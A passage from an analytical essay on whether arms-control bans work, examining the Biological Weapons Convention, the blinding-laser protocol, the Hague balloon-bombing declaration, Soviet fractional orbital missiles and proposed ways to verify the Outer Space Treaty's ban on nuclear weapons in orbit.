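Defenders of the convention reply that the Soviet violation, though enormous, is only part of the record. CBW Events observes that biological weapons never became as widespread as many commentators had feared, and gives the convention a major part of the credit. Nearly 190 states have joined it. The United States destroyed its weapons before ratifying and has had no offensive programme since. Besides the Soviet Union, the best-documented offenders are South Africa, which ran a small programme in the 1980s, and Iraq, which had signed but not yet ratified the convention.

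A sceptic could object that this reply counts only the offenders we know about. It is still fairly persuasive, but more because most of those states had little motive to cheat than because of the record. Most had no programme to give up and no enemy against whom germ weapons would be much use, so a starting suspicion of 20 percent is far too high for them. The sceptic's argument is strongest for a handful of states with large laboratories, serious rivals and a habit of secrecy, whose compliance also matters most.

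Defenders can also argue that inspectors might have missed the Soviet programme. In January 1991, British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites, knowing from the defector Pasechnik where to go and what to look for. They found a chamber built for explosive tests and more production capacity than civilian work seemed to need, and they left convinced that the programme was offensive. But their hosts denied it, and the visitors had no proof that would have satisfied a neutral judge. Ordinary treaty inspectors in 1980, without Pasechnik's information, would probably have found less evidence.

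Iraq is a fairer test of what inspections can do, because after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War the UN's inspectors had wider powers than any treaty grants. Early on they visited al-Hakam, Iraq's main anthrax plant, which its managers described as an animal feed factory. The inspectors took until 1995 to discredit that story, largely by using paperwork to trace imports of about 39 tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria and finding that Iraq could not account for some 17 tonnes. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had made biological agents, but it admitted putting them into weapons only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected that August.

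So inspectors can find a hidden biological programme if they have the power to trace its purchases, though it takes time. Even imperfect inspections would help. If they raised the chance of exposure from one in ten to one in two, a clean record would lower the original 20 percent suspicion to 11 percent instead of 18. They would also make cheating harder, since a programme of 60,000 people is far harder to run if every site must be ready for inspectors.

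### After detection

The discussion above ends when a violation is exposed. Fred Iklé, a Rand Corporation analyst who later headed ACDA, thought the harder problem was what came next. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection deters a state only if it expects the consequences to outweigh the gains from cheating. He returned to the point in a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?"

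Iklé doubted that world opinion would do much, because people forget quickly. The injured country might also prefer to overlook a breach it could no longer undo, for the sake of other plans. If it responded militarily but only restored the balance that would have existed without the treaty, the cheat would lose only what it had gained, so c would equal g in the inequality. A party that stood to gain 10 and had a 90 percent chance of being caught would still expect to come out ahead by 1, before counting the burden of hiding the work. Iklé therefore wanted governments to show in advance that they would go beyond restoring the balance, and would accept higher military spending and a more dangerous rivalry.

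Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, reviewed forty years of experience and found much of Iklé's pessimism justified. With germ weapons, even restoring the balance was not a real option, because the United States did not want to rebuild an arsenal it considered useless. Allies were also slow to trust American evidence. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins in Southeast Asia, in a substance known as yellow rain. Many American allies were not persuaded, and Meselson and other scientists attributed the yellow spots to bee droppings. The episode made it harder to win support for other accusations, including well-founded ones.

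London and Washington responded to Pasechnik's information much as Iklé had predicted. In 1990 they raised it privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, and did not announce it or take it to the Security Council. They needed Gorbachev's cooperation on German reunification and on treaties to cut nuclear and conventional forces. Keeping quiet may well have been wise, but for more than two years it made the convention's public record look better than the two governments knew it to be. The public hears of a breach only if some government notices it and then discloses it. If the chance of each step is one in two, the public learns of only one breach in four.

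Roberts found few cases in which anyone had brought a violator back into compliance except through a change of regime, and he gave Russia as his example. Even there, the return to compliance was incomplete. In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's biological sites, starting with civilian ones. The visits stopped within a few years, before Russia had opened any of its main military laboratories, including the one in Yekaterinburg.

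## Did the ban stop blinding lasers, or did armies not need them?

Protocol IV has no inspectors, yet nobody has proved that any state has broken it. Supporters of the ban credit the rule and the revulsion behind it, while sceptics think armies gave up a weapon they did not need. Both sides can cite the US Army's experience. On 31 August 1995 it ordered rifle-mounted lasers that could destroy an eye, and five weeks later the whole programme was cancelled.

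### The weapons of the early 1990s

Visible and near-infrared lasers blind easily because their beams pass through the front of the eye and the lens focuses them onto a tiny spot on the retina. Binoculars and gunsights make the injury worse by gathering more of the beam. Peters (1996), in *Blinding Laser Weapons*, traces American work on blinding lasers to the mid-1970s, when two companies won contracts to develop them for attack helicopters. By 1995 the United States had spent, by some estimates, more than $400 million on these weapons but had not fully fielded any.

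At least five American designs existed as prototypes. Two of them, Stingray and Dazer, were sent to the Gulf War in 1991 but never fired at the enemy, according to Human Rights Watch's report *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995). The most advanced was the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), which a soldier would fix to an M16 rifle. The army said the weapon could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet (about 900 metres), and planned to buy roughly 2,500 for between $85,000 and $100,000 each.

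China's version was the ZM-87, a tripod-mounted laser that the state arms company Norinco displayed at a fair in the Philippines in the spring of 1995. Doswald-Beck quotes the sales leaflet, which listed using laser pulses "to injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes as a major application. According to published estimates, the laser could permanently injure the naked eye at two to three kilometres and temporarily dazzle it at up to ten. China reportedly made only about 22 before production ended in 2000.

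Lasers had probably injured soldiers before the ban. American military medical intelligence thought it highly probable that lasers had caused eye injuries in the Iran-Iraq war of the 1980s, and at least two Americans suffered such injuries in the Gulf War. Protocol IV was still preemptive because no army was yet using blinding lasers regularly, though they were close to mass production.

### How Washington changed its mind

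In 1986, Sweden and Switzerland proposed outlawing the use of lasers against people. A few interested states objected, and most others thought the weapons were science fiction. The ICRC held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. Defenders of the weapons argued that it is better to be blinded than killed. Their opponents replied that conventional weapons kill only about a quarter of the soldiers they hit, and that about half of the wounded return to duty within fifty days. Many soldiers blinded for life by a laser might therefore have recovered from an ordinary wound. Human Rights Watch added that an army would often blind soldiers to make them easier to shoot.

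In 1994 the ICRC published a brochure on blinding lasers whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, linking the new weapon to an old taboo. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol banning such lasers. At a preparatory meeting that month, only the United States opposed any such protocol, and it could have blocked the ban because the CCW's parties adopt protocols by consensus. The US Army's lawyers had concluded in 1988 that blinding an enemy soldier with a laser was lawful.

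The Norinco leaflet and the plans for the LCMS then persuaded many governments that the danger was real. In May, Human Rights Watch published details of ten American programmes. The Pentagon reviewed its policy after sending three experimental lasers to Somalia that January, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. In July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry, supporting a ban.

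The army signed the $16.8 million LCMS production contract anyway, for 50 weapons and 25 low-power training units. The next day, Perry announced that his department prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support an international ban. The review conference opened in Vienna on 25 September. The deputy secretary of defence ordered the LCMS cancelled on 5 October, and eight days later the conference adopted Protocol IV, whose wording closely followed Perry's.

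### What the cancellation shows

The cancellation is the best evidence that something other than military usefulness mattered. The army had a contractor, a budget and a plan to buy thousands of weapons. It could also have argued that the LCMS was legal under the new rule. The rule's phrase "unenhanced vision" means the naked eye or an eye behind ordinary glasses, and the army described the LCMS as a weapon against optical equipment, though a beam aimed at binoculars would pass through them and burn the user's eye. Human Rights Watch suspected that the Pentagon had chosen the phrase to save its existing programmes. The Pentagon gave up the weapon even though the wording might have protected it, which suggests that the weapon had become an embarrassment.

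But the army's plans did not reflect strong demand across the armed forces. Perry had found that few senior officers considered blinding a useful or appropriate tactic. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said that many people were uncomfortable with it and that "there were no ascertainable military requirements". His explanation gives some support to both accounts, but it does not show which reason would have been enough alone.

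The legal obligation cannot explain the cancellation, because it did not yet exist. Protocol IV took effect in 1998, and the United States did not join until 2009. As with the countries von Stein studied, behaviour changed before the promise became binding. The campaign and the approaching conference could still have caused the change, since negotiating a ban in Vienna while buying the weapon at home would have been awkward.

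The protocol's text had a clearer effect in the following months. In November 1995 an army lawyer wrote that it outlawed only mass blinding and left soldiers free to blind individual enemies. Two members of Congress objected, and Perry rejected this reading in May 1996. He acknowledged that the protocol allowed research and production, but said his department had "no intent to spend money developing weapons we are prohibited from using". The department thus treated a ban on use as a reason not to spend money on the weapons, much as Chayes and Chayes would expect of officials who follow the rule already in place.

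### Why the weapon was easy to give up

Some of the best evidence that armies did not need blinding lasers comes from people who campaigned for the ban. After interviewing people in the American programmes, Human Rights Watch concluded that the weapons had very limited military value. They needed a clear line of sight, and smoke or dust could weaken the beam. The operator could not easily tell whether he had hit anyone. Against a sniper, the laser had to line up almost exactly with his telescopic sight. Armies with accurate long-range missiles and guns had better ways to attack most of the same targets. The Stingray and Dazer lasers were also not used in the Gulf War, four years before the ban, which makes it harder to credit the ban with all the restraint since.

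Countermeasures were a weaker reason for restraint. Britain gave its ground troops protective goggles in the Gulf War, and Germany gave them to pilots patrolling over Iraq. Goggles work well against a known wavelength, but a laser that emits several at once, or switches between them, is much harder to block.

The protocol also left armies free to use lasers in many other ways. They kept rangefinders, dazzlers and lasers that destroy sensors. They may even burn an enemy soldier to death with a laser if they otherwise obey the laws of war, an oddity that Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* criticises.

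Armies also had reason to give up blinding lasers because other armies would soon have had them. The ICRC expected mass-produced models to cost no more than an ordinary rifle. Experts at its 1991 meeting predicted that rich countries would keep their lead for 20 or 30 years at most. The US Marine Corps warned that its own men risked permanent blindness whenever they looked at an enemy through binoculars. An army might like to be the only one with blinding lasers but still prefer that nobody had them than that everybody did. In the earlier inequality, its gain from a breach (g) would be short-lived, and the harm it suffered if caught (c) would include its own soldiers being blinded in return.

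### Weapons that tolerate regulation

The lawyer Sean Watts turns the sceptics' case into a general theory in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (2015). He reviews attempts to regulate weapons from poison and the crossbow to the atomic bomb, and argues that a weapon's traits help determine whether regulation succeeds. States resist limits on weapons that work well, that reach targets nothing else can reach, or that threaten to upset the military order. They accept limits more readily when a weapon is not yet in service, causes wounds that doctors cannot treat, or horrifies the public.

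Blinding lasers fit the tolerant type fairly well, since they offered no special access to the enemy and caused permanent injuries. Yet Watts notes that states rejected early proposals to ban them and that the ban took a long effort to achieve. He also admits that politics, timing and personalities can outweigh any technical trait. This makes the theory hard to refute, because its defenders can always credit politics when a campaign to ban a resistant weapon succeeds. Watts also drew his traits from the same history they are supposed to explain.

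Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, combines Watts's list with her own into twelve traits that make a ban more likely to succeed. She was responding to Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, which presented Protocol IV as a model for a ban on autonomous weapons, meaning those that select and attack targets without human control. She argues that the laser ban worked because states knew exactly what they were giving up and had substitutes for it. American troops in Iraq, for example, could often use dazzlers for the same purpose. She expects neither condition to hold for autonomous weapons, and Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, is similarly doubtful.

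Human Rights Watch concedes that blinding lasers would not have transformed warfare, but argues that autonomous weapons might, and that this makes a ban on them more urgent. That is a good reason for states to want a ban, but it does not answer Crootof's doubt that they would accept one. Its suggestion that stigma may have restrained even states outside the protocol is more relevant. If it did, counting the protocol's parties understates the ban's effect.

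The lawyer Natalie Nunn puts more weight on timing in *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (Lieber Institute, 2026). She argues that an early and precise rule steered laser development before armies came to depend on the weapon. She contrasts this with anti-personnel landmines, which many armies already had when states banned them in 1997 and several European countries moved to take up again in 2025. The contrast is fair, but landmines are also more useful than blinding lasers to a country that fears invasion, so the comparison cannot show whether armies went without blinding lasers because the ban came early or because few wanted them.

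### Injured eyes and denials

When Crootof wrote in 2015, she said that no party had violated the protocol and no state had used permanently blinding lasers in armed conflict. Nobody has publicly proved otherwise since. People have nevertheless aimed lasers at ships and aircraft many times, and several crews have reported injuries or temporary blindness:

- In April 1997 a Canadian helicopter pilot and an American naval officer reported eye injuries after photographing a Russian merchant ship, the *Kapitan Man*, near the coast of Washington State.
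- In 2018 the United States complained to China that lasers from near its base in Djibouti had slightly injured two American airmen.
- In February 2023 the Philippines said a Chinese coast guard ship had temporarily blinded sailors with a green laser in the South China Sea.
- In July 2025 Germany accused a Chinese warship of aiming a laser at a German surveillance aircraft over the Red Sea.
- In November 2025 Britain said the Russian ship *Yantar* had directed lasers at pilots who were tracking it north of Scotland.

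China denied the accusations over Djibouti and the Red Sea. In the Philippine case, it said its crew had used a handheld speed detector and a green pointer to measure distance and signal direction.

Such incidents date back to at least 1989, when Soviet ships aimed lasers at American aircraft four times in October and November, injuring a crew member's eyes in one case. The two countries had signed an agreement against such conduct that June, but it did not take effect until January 1990.

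Dazzlers have meanwhile become ordinary equipment. American soldiers used them at checkpoints in Iraq to warn drivers who did not stop, and since about 2020 the US Navy has fitted some destroyers with a laser that dazzles drones' sensors. Physics Today's *Laser blinding weapons in Iraq* (2006), a summary of a *Los Angeles Times* report, criticized the treaty for not stopping the American military from developing blinding lasers. This is true of lasers that blind temporarily, which the treaty never banned.

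Human Rights Watch's *HRW Questions US Laser Programs* (1998) warned that dazzlers might be blinding weapons "in disguise". Some recent dazzlers reduce the risk of blinding with a rangefinder that cuts the power when someone comes too close. The ban may have encouraged such designs, but armies also had their own reason to want them, because troops can accidentally injure one another with dazzlers.

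The most troubling evidence concerns China, which joined the protocol in 1998. In December 2015 its military newspaper described several portable "blinding" lasers and reportedly said they could blind targets at short range or damage night-vision equipment. Even if the description was accurate, owning such weapons would not breach the protocol.

### Why an injury does not prove a breach

An ophthalmologist may be able to show that a laser damaged a retina, but Article 1 of the *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) covers only weapons "specifically designed" to blind permanently. An accuser must also identify the laser, show what its makers designed it to do, and show that the victim wasn't looking through binoculars.

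In the *Kapitan Man* case, the Pentagon found the American officer's injury consistent with exposure to a laser but could not determine where the beam had come from. A limited search of the ship found no laser. Even if investigators had found one, the owner could have called it a rangefinder, because many rangefinders use the same wavelengths as blinding weapons and can also injure the eye.

Even a laser's power does not show whether it is meant to blind or to dazzle, because the danger also depends on distance. If a dazzler delivers exactly the safe limit to an eye 200 metres away, it could deliver up to 16 times that limit at 50 metres, since far from the source a beam's intensity falls with the square of the distance. A soldier who fires it at 50 metres may permanently blind someone with a weapon designed only to dazzle.

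The negotiators considered simpler rules. Sweden wanted to forbid using a laser against people "with the intention or expected result" of seriously damaging their eyesight. The ICRC proposed outlawing blinding as a method of warfare, and France and Germany supported such a ban. The United States and Britain opposed it because they feared that soldiers who blinded someone by accident might be charged with war crimes. Under the final text, legality depends instead on what the weapon was designed to do. This protects honest users of rangefinders, but it also means that the best evidence of a breach is in design papers, test results and manuals that belong to the accused government. Norinco's leaflet was evidence of this kind because it used the word "injure", which a more careful company would leave out.

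Someone who deliberately blinds an enemy with an ordinary rangefinder may not violate Article 1. Article 2 gives an accuser a better argument, because it requires parties to take "all feasible precautions" against permanent blindness whenever they use lasers, but the accuser must still prove what the user could have avoided. The protocol is also hard to apply to incidents at sea, because it was written for armed conflict and most of these incidents happen in peacetime. When a Chinese destroyer aimed a laser at an American patrol aircraft near Guam in 2020, the US Navy cited a code of conduct for encounters at sea.

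### What would settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would be a record of a government that wanted a blinding laser, could have built one, and gave it up because of the protocol. Many countries must review the legality of new weapons before adopting them. A review in which lawyers rejected a laser that commanders had requested would be hard for the sceptics to dismiss, but governments rarely publish these reviews.

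The LCMS comes closest to being a weapon that the ban stopped. The army wanted it, and the Pentagon cancelled it as the ban took shape, but we lack a full account of the decision. The cancellation would be strong evidence that the ban mattered if officials had judged the weapon valuable and given it up to secure the protocol. If they were already planning to cut a weapon that few generals wanted, the conference may have affected only the timing.

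Comparing countries that joined the protocol with those that did not could also help. In 1995 the Pentagon believed that Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria wanted to turn commercial lasers into weapons against eyes and sensors. Iran, North Korea and Syria still had not joined the protocol when Watts wrote twenty years later. If they had built blinding lasers while similar countries inside the protocol had not, the case that the ban worked would be stronger. The public evidence is limited. In 2003, for instance, the press reported that North Korea had aimed a laser, possibly a ZM-87, at two American helicopters near its border with the South.

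Low military value probably explains why states could agree to the ban and why they have had little reason to break it. The campaign and the ban probably hastened the end of the LCMS and made dazzlers the safer choice for armies that wanted to use lasers against people. There is much less reason to think that Protocol IV has held back a government that badly wanted to blind its enemies. Better evidence could come from China, where Norinco built a laser weapon, advertised it for injuring eyes, and then stopped making it. If Norinco stopped because of the protocol, the case that the ban mattered would be much stronger, but the company may simply have found too few buyers.

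## What happens when the banned thing becomes useful

Protocol IV has probably never bound a government that badly wanted blinding lasers. The bans on dropping bombs from the air and on putting nuclear weapons in space are harder tests, because both became more useful after states had renounced them. In the earlier inequality, the incentive to defect (g) rose while the promise stayed the same.

### The five-year ban on bombs from balloons

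In July 1899, the Hague conference that renounced gas shells also adopted a declaration against dropping projectiles or explosives from balloons or "by other new methods of a similar nature". The declaration provided for no inspectors, and its parties gave up almost nothing, because balloons drifted with the wind and nobody could aim a bomb from one. Austria had sent unmanned balloons carrying bombs over Venice in 1849, to little effect.

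The delegates first favoured a permanent ban, but William Crozier, an American army captain, persuaded them to limit it to five years. He accepted that bombs from a drifting balloon would fall on both soldiers and bystanders, but he thought a steerable aircraft might one day hit the decisive point of a battle and so shorten it. The delegates therefore renounced the weapon for about as long as they expected it to be useless. Negotiators rarely make the selection argument so openly.

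Nobody is known to have broken the ban during its term, which overlapped with the Russo-Japanese War. By the second conference in 1907, the ban had lapsed, Ferdinand von Zeppelin's airships were flying in Germany, and the French army had its own airship. The conference renewed the ban until the end of a third conference, which governments expected to hold around 1915. France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia had all accepted the first declaration, but none of them signed the second. Britain had not accepted the first but signed the second. It lagged behind in airships, and the Channel would no longer protect it from attack. The renewed ban ceased to apply in any war that a non-party joined, so it bound nobody in the First World War.

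In November 1911 an Italian pilot, Giulio Gavotti, dropped small bombs on Ottoman positions near Tripoli in the first known bombing raid by aeroplane. By January 1915 German airships were bombing English towns. The 1907 declaration has technically never expired, because it was to last until the end of a third conference that never met.

The balloon ban was almost never violated, but the states that wanted the weapon had no need to violate it. They could let the first ban expire and decline to join the second. The 1907 conference also banned bombarding undefended towns "by whatever means", a phrase delegates chose to include attacks from the air. That rule bound more of these states, but during the next war air forces argued about which towns counted as undefended.

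### The missile that went part of the way round

The Outer Space Treaty has no expiry date, so a state that later wanted orbital weapons would have to withdraw, cheat or find a way around the text. The Soviet Union was already testing a way around it when the treaty took effect in October 1967.

An ordinary intercontinental missile flies in an arc that peaks more than 1,000 kilometres up. In the 1960s, American radars facing north across the Arctic could detect one about 15 minutes before it hit. The Soviet Fractional Orbital Bombardment System (FOBS) used a modified R-36 missile to put its warhead into an orbit only about 150 kilometres up. The warhead could fly south over the Antarctic and approach the United States from the south, where there were no warning radars. A retrorocket would slow the warhead before it completed a full orbit, dropping it on its target. The Space Review's *Bombs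 in orbit?*, a history based on documents from the Johnson administration, puts the warhead's power at two to three megatons.

Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, announced the tests on 3 November 1967. He said they did not violate the treaty because the test vehicles carried no nuclear warhead and came down before completing an orbit, and because the treaty did not forbid developing a weapon. Some members of Congress were angry. State Department officials, who had no warning of the announcement, argued internally that nothing in the treaty limited it to full orbits.

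The officials had a point, because a warhead moving at orbital speed will keep circling unless a rocket stops it. It has arguably been "placed in orbit" even if it stays there for only half an hour. But McNamara's other two reasons were enough to clear the tests, and deployment did not change the legal position much. A FOBS missile in its silo was not in orbit, so its owner would have broken Article IV only by firing it to start a nuclear war.

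The administration nevertheless went further than it needed to. It overruled the State Department, which then held that even a test with a live warhead would have been lawful, because the treaty was meant to cover weapons that stayed in orbit more permanently. The Space Review attributes this leniency mainly to the fact that the administration needed Soviet help to finish the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considered far more important. American radars and satellites had detected the tests, but the government had a reason not to complain. Iklé had predicted this kind of reluctance six years earlier.

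Starting in 1969, the Soviet Union deployed 18 of the missiles, all at its Baikonur test range in Kazakhstan. By then it had more than a thousand ordinary intercontinental missiles. The equipment for entering and leaving orbit added weight, so the R-36 had to carry a smaller warhead, which was also less accurate. In the early 1970s the United States began using satellites that could detect the heat of a launch whichever way the missile flew. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 then left few American defences to evade.

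The SALT II agreement of 1979 explicitly banned fractional orbital missiles. It required the Soviet Union to dismantle 12 of its 18 launchers but let it convert the other six for testing. The United States never ratified SALT II, but both countries said they would respect it, and the last of these missiles left service in 1983. By then they had lost most of their military value, so this rule, too, seems to have reflected the weapon's declining usefulness more than it restrained its use. Interest in such missiles has since returned along with missile defence. In 2018 Vladimir Putin showed a video of a new missile, Sarmat, attacking by the southern route, and the State Department did not call it a breach of Article IV.

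### What is known about Russia's nuclear satellite

The orbital ban now faces a more serious test. In February 2022 Russia launched Cosmos 2553 into an orbit about 2,000 kilometres up, where radiation is unusually strong. Danagoulian (2025), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with Cosmic Protons*, reports that Russia says the satellite is for surveillance and remote sensing. American officials suspect it tests parts for a nuclear weapon meant to destroy satellites. They have not publicly claimed that Cosmos 2553 carries a warhead.

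The White House confirmed in February 2024 that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon, and said Russia had not deployed it. That April the United States and Japan asked the UN Security Council to reaffirm the Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. Thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia vetoed the resolution. Russia said it wanted a ban on every kind of weapon in space. The draft also urged states not to develop nuclear weapons for use in orbit, though Article IV of the treaty does not forbid developing them. The veto is suspicious, but a government with no such weapon could have cast it for either reason.

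In 2024, the US Defense Intelligence Agency publicly judged that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Moscow Considers Deploying Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2026). The agency kept to that assessment in a November 2026 report, which warns that such a weapon could disable thousands of satellites, according to David's *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds* (2026).

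On 23 November, the German broadcasters WDR and NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported on Western intelligence warnings from early November about a Russian nuclear-armed satellite called Sputnik-S. According to the warnings, the satellite has been fully built and kept near Moscow for several years, and Russia could launch it within 60 days and have it ready for use soon afterwards. The German armed forces' Space Command thought a launch could come before the end of December. Lewis (2026) goes through these claims in *Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December*.

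Lewis, an arms control specialist, points out that the German stories do not preserve the wording of the original warnings. They report that Russia "could" launch, that Western services assume it intends to, and that it apparently plans to. These claims are very different, since a country can have the ability to launch a satellite for years without intending to. The reporters' sources are anonymous, and Lewis could not tell how confident the intelligence analysts were.

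The Kremlin dismissed the reports the same day (The Moscow Times, 2026, *Kremlin Dismisses Reports About Alleged Nuclear-Armed Satellite Launch*). Russia's embassy in Berlin called them propaganda and said Russia strictly observed the Outer Space Treaty. The German intelligence service and Space Command would neither confirm nor deny the story to Newsweek (Cook, 2026, *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?*). On 6 December, Corradini still wrote that the launch might happen before the end of the year (2026, *Rusia desplegaría un arma nuclear en el espacio*).

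Even if the German reports are entirely true, Russia has not yet broken the treaty, because Article IV does not cover a satellite in storage. Russia could lawfully launch Sputnik-S if it first left the treaty, but leaving takes a year's notice, which Russia has not given.

Russia, however, has stopped observing a related rule. The Registration Convention of 1975 requires states to tell the United Nations about the objects they launch, including their orbits and general function. Russia has told the UN that it will stop doing this for military satellites, according to *Russia tells the UN it will no longer report its military satellites* (Gohd, 2026), published on 3 December. A Taiwanese news report, *俄羅斯終止向聯合國通報軍用衛星 撕毀半世紀太空公約* (林, 2026), adds that Russia cited a domestic law from July 2025. Russia left Cosmos 2600, a military satellite launched in early February 2026, out of its reports and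 explained the new policy in a filing that August.

The policy covers every Russian military satellite and began months before the German reports, so the timing is less ominous than it looks. The policy also conceals less than one might expect, because Russia's entries had long described military satellites with a stock phrase about serving the defence ministry. An entry for Sputnik-S would probably not have mentioned a bomb.

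### Why a single bomb is worth more than it was

In December 1966, American officials reassured themselves that "a single weapon in space would not upset the balance" between the superpowers. They were thinking of bombs for attacking cities, but a single bomb used against satellites may be enough to upset that balance.

There are also many more satellites to attack. *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear weapon into orbit?* (Cotterell, 2026) cites an estimate of about 15,800 working satellites. Almost half belong to Starlink, the internet service of the American company SpaceX. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (Huber, 2026) puts the number of Starlink satellites in steady operation in March 2026 at 7,852. Ukraine's army has relied on Starlink for its communications, and the Pentagon buys the service too. Russia has told the UN that "quasi-civilian infrastructure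 may become a legitimate target for retaliation".

Russia has a missile that can destroy a satellite, and used it against one of its own in 2021. But shooting down even fifty Starlink satellites would make little difference to a network of thousands. A nuclear explosion could damage a large part of the network at once. In *Detecting hidden nuclear weapons in space may be possible using cosmic rays* (Kovac, 2026), Lewis says that detonating a few nuclear weapons would be the easiest way to get rid of the network.

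Estimates of the damage differ greatly. Huber writes that one explosion would immediately affect about 20 percent of the low Earth orbit band, and that electrons trapped by the Earth's magnetic field could damage satellites for months or years. 林 mentions research suggesting that nearly 98 percent of satellites could fail within a week. Starfish Prime showed how hard it is to predict the damage from trapped electrons, so neither Russia nor its rivals can be sure what a bomb would achieve.

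This explains why Russia might want to explode a nuclear weapon in space, but not why it would keep one there. It could put the same bomb on a missile in a silo, as the United States did in the 1960s, and comply with Article IV until it fired. Its incentive to break the ban is therefore only whatever advantage an orbital bomb has over that missile. Huber suggests one advantage, that an enemy with good missile defences might shoot down a bomb launched from the ground. The United States has been planning interceptors in orbit since 2025. These could threaten a missile on its way up, and they would be targets for a bomb already in space. A bomb in orbit would also give less warning, and Russia could use its presence as a threat in a crisis.

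So the gain is probably higher than in 1967, but smaller than one would expect from the number of vulnerable satellites. A nuclear explosion would also wreck Russian and Chinese satellites, so the weapon is hard to use except in a desperate war.

In the earlier illustration, a state complied because one hidden bomb would gain it only 0.5, below a threshold of 1.1. If one bomb now gains it 8 and nothing else has changed, the ban fails. Raising the chance of detection from 1 to 90 percent would lift the threshold to 10 and restore compliance. But if Russia, already under heavy sanctions, had only 5 left to lose instead of 10, the threshold would be 5.5, and the ban would fail even with a 90 percent chance of detection.

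### What outsiders can see

The American and German disclosures are some evidence that a breach would be noticed. If they are accurate, intelligence services learned of a secret weapon years before its launch. They must have done so without watching satellites, since Sputnik-S has reportedly never left the ground. But the public can do little with such knowledge, because Russia denies everything and the agencies will not reveal their sources.

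Tracking a new satellite after launch would not show whether it carried a weapon either. Radar and telescopes would follow it within hours, whether or not Russia registered it, and could measure its orbit and detect whether it manoeuvred or tumbled. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell notes in 林's report that outsiders would still not know an unregistered satellite's name, design or mission. An orbit close to that of Cosmos 2553 would be a clue, but a sensor platform could use the same orbit. An American memo of February 1967 expressed very high confidence that the United States could detect any launch, but said that a disguised weapon might be impossible to identify. The obstacle was partly political, since American negotiators in 1966 had instructions to walk out if access to satellites became a requirement.

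### Ways to check a satellite

Three research organisations met with officials and experts in Geneva in May 2026 to discuss how to verify Article IV. Their summary, GCSP's *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (2026), reports that most participants considered reopening the treaty unrealistic. They preferred to add practices alongside it, such as sharing tracking data and inviting inspections. The Secure World Foundation (2026), one of the three, announced a second meeting in New York for 21 October. According to Cotterell, a joint report in November called verification challenging but "feasible".

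The simplest check is on the ground, where an inspector with a radiation detector could stand next to the satellite before the rocket's nose cone closes and measure for as long as necessary. Cotterell is studying whether methods that already track civilian nuclear material could work here. But an inspector who gets that close may learn too much, as American defence officials feared in 1962. Inspectors would also have to cover every launch and stay with each payload until liftoff. A government that has just stopped announcing its military satellites is unlikely to agree to this.

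A second satellite could instead look for radiation in orbit. Plutonium and uranium emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, which a gamma spectrometer can recognise. The spectrometer only receives radiation, so it can be used without the other side's permission, but the signal weakens quickly with distance. It would also have to distinguish a weapon from the small reactors and plutonium batteries that power some spacecraft. Several participants in Geneva thought this was possible if the inspecting satellite got close enough and shielding did not block the signal.

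Danagoulian found a way to use the strong radiation around Cosmos 2553. At that height, fast protons trapped by the Earth's magnetic field constantly strike any satellite. When they hit the heavy uranium casing of a thermonuclear weapon, they knock out many neutrons, whereas the aluminium in an ordinary satellite releases very few. In Danagoulian's simulation, a 30-by-30-centimetre detector follows the suspect satellite from four kilometres away. Over a week, the weapon gives off more than two trillion neutrons. Only about 1,200 reach the detector, which is expected to register five and has a 99 percent chance of registering at least one. Ten detectors at one kilometre would need about an hour.

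In 2022 a Russian satellite passed within four kilometres of a commercial American one without causing a crisis. The United States had prepared a legal argument for such approaches in 1967, when a Pentagon official reasoned that a bomb in orbit was not peaceful and so had no protection from inspection. Participants in Geneva were more worried that an uninvited approach might lead to a confrontation.

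Nobody has built Danagoulian's detector, and its predicted results assume an unshielded weapon. Lead and tungsten also give off neutrons when protons hit them, so a positive result could have another explanation. The method also depends on the radiation belt, which is much weaker in the lower orbits where Starlink satellites fly. A state could hide a weapon there, among thousands of similar satellites.

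Huber, a physicist at Virginia Tech, studied that harder problem. He proposes inspection satellites that fire a weak beam of high-energy photons, which would split some of the atoms in a warhead and release neutrons. In his simulations, 69 inspectors could check all of Starlink in five years with a 90 percent chance of finding a single warhead. Checking a random tenth of the fleet would take only 17, but the chance of finding a single warhead would fall to 9 percent, because it would have a 10 percent chance of being in the sample and a 90 percent chance of being detected if it was. With five warheads, the chance of finding at least one rises to 37 percent. Sampling therefore works better against an arsenal than against a single bomb, and a single bomb is now the main worry. The beam would add less than 1 percent to the radiation a satellite normally receives in five years, but no owner would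 accept it without an agreement.

Radiography requires even more cooperation. One inspector satellite sends X-rays through the suspect satellite to a second inspector on the far side, and all three have to stay aligned. Dense objects such as a warhead show up as shadows. The image might also show the insides of a spy satellite, so its owner would object for the same reason as to an inspection before launch.

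Even with better instruments, countries could still disagree about who should interpret the results. Some participants in Geneva expected rivals to dismiss a US-led inspection as rigged, and wanted to share the data with neutral countries. The November report recommends agreeing in advance on how to handle disputed evidence. It also proposes joint tests of detection methods, which would be easier to arrange than an inspection of a real military satellite.

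### How the explanations hold up

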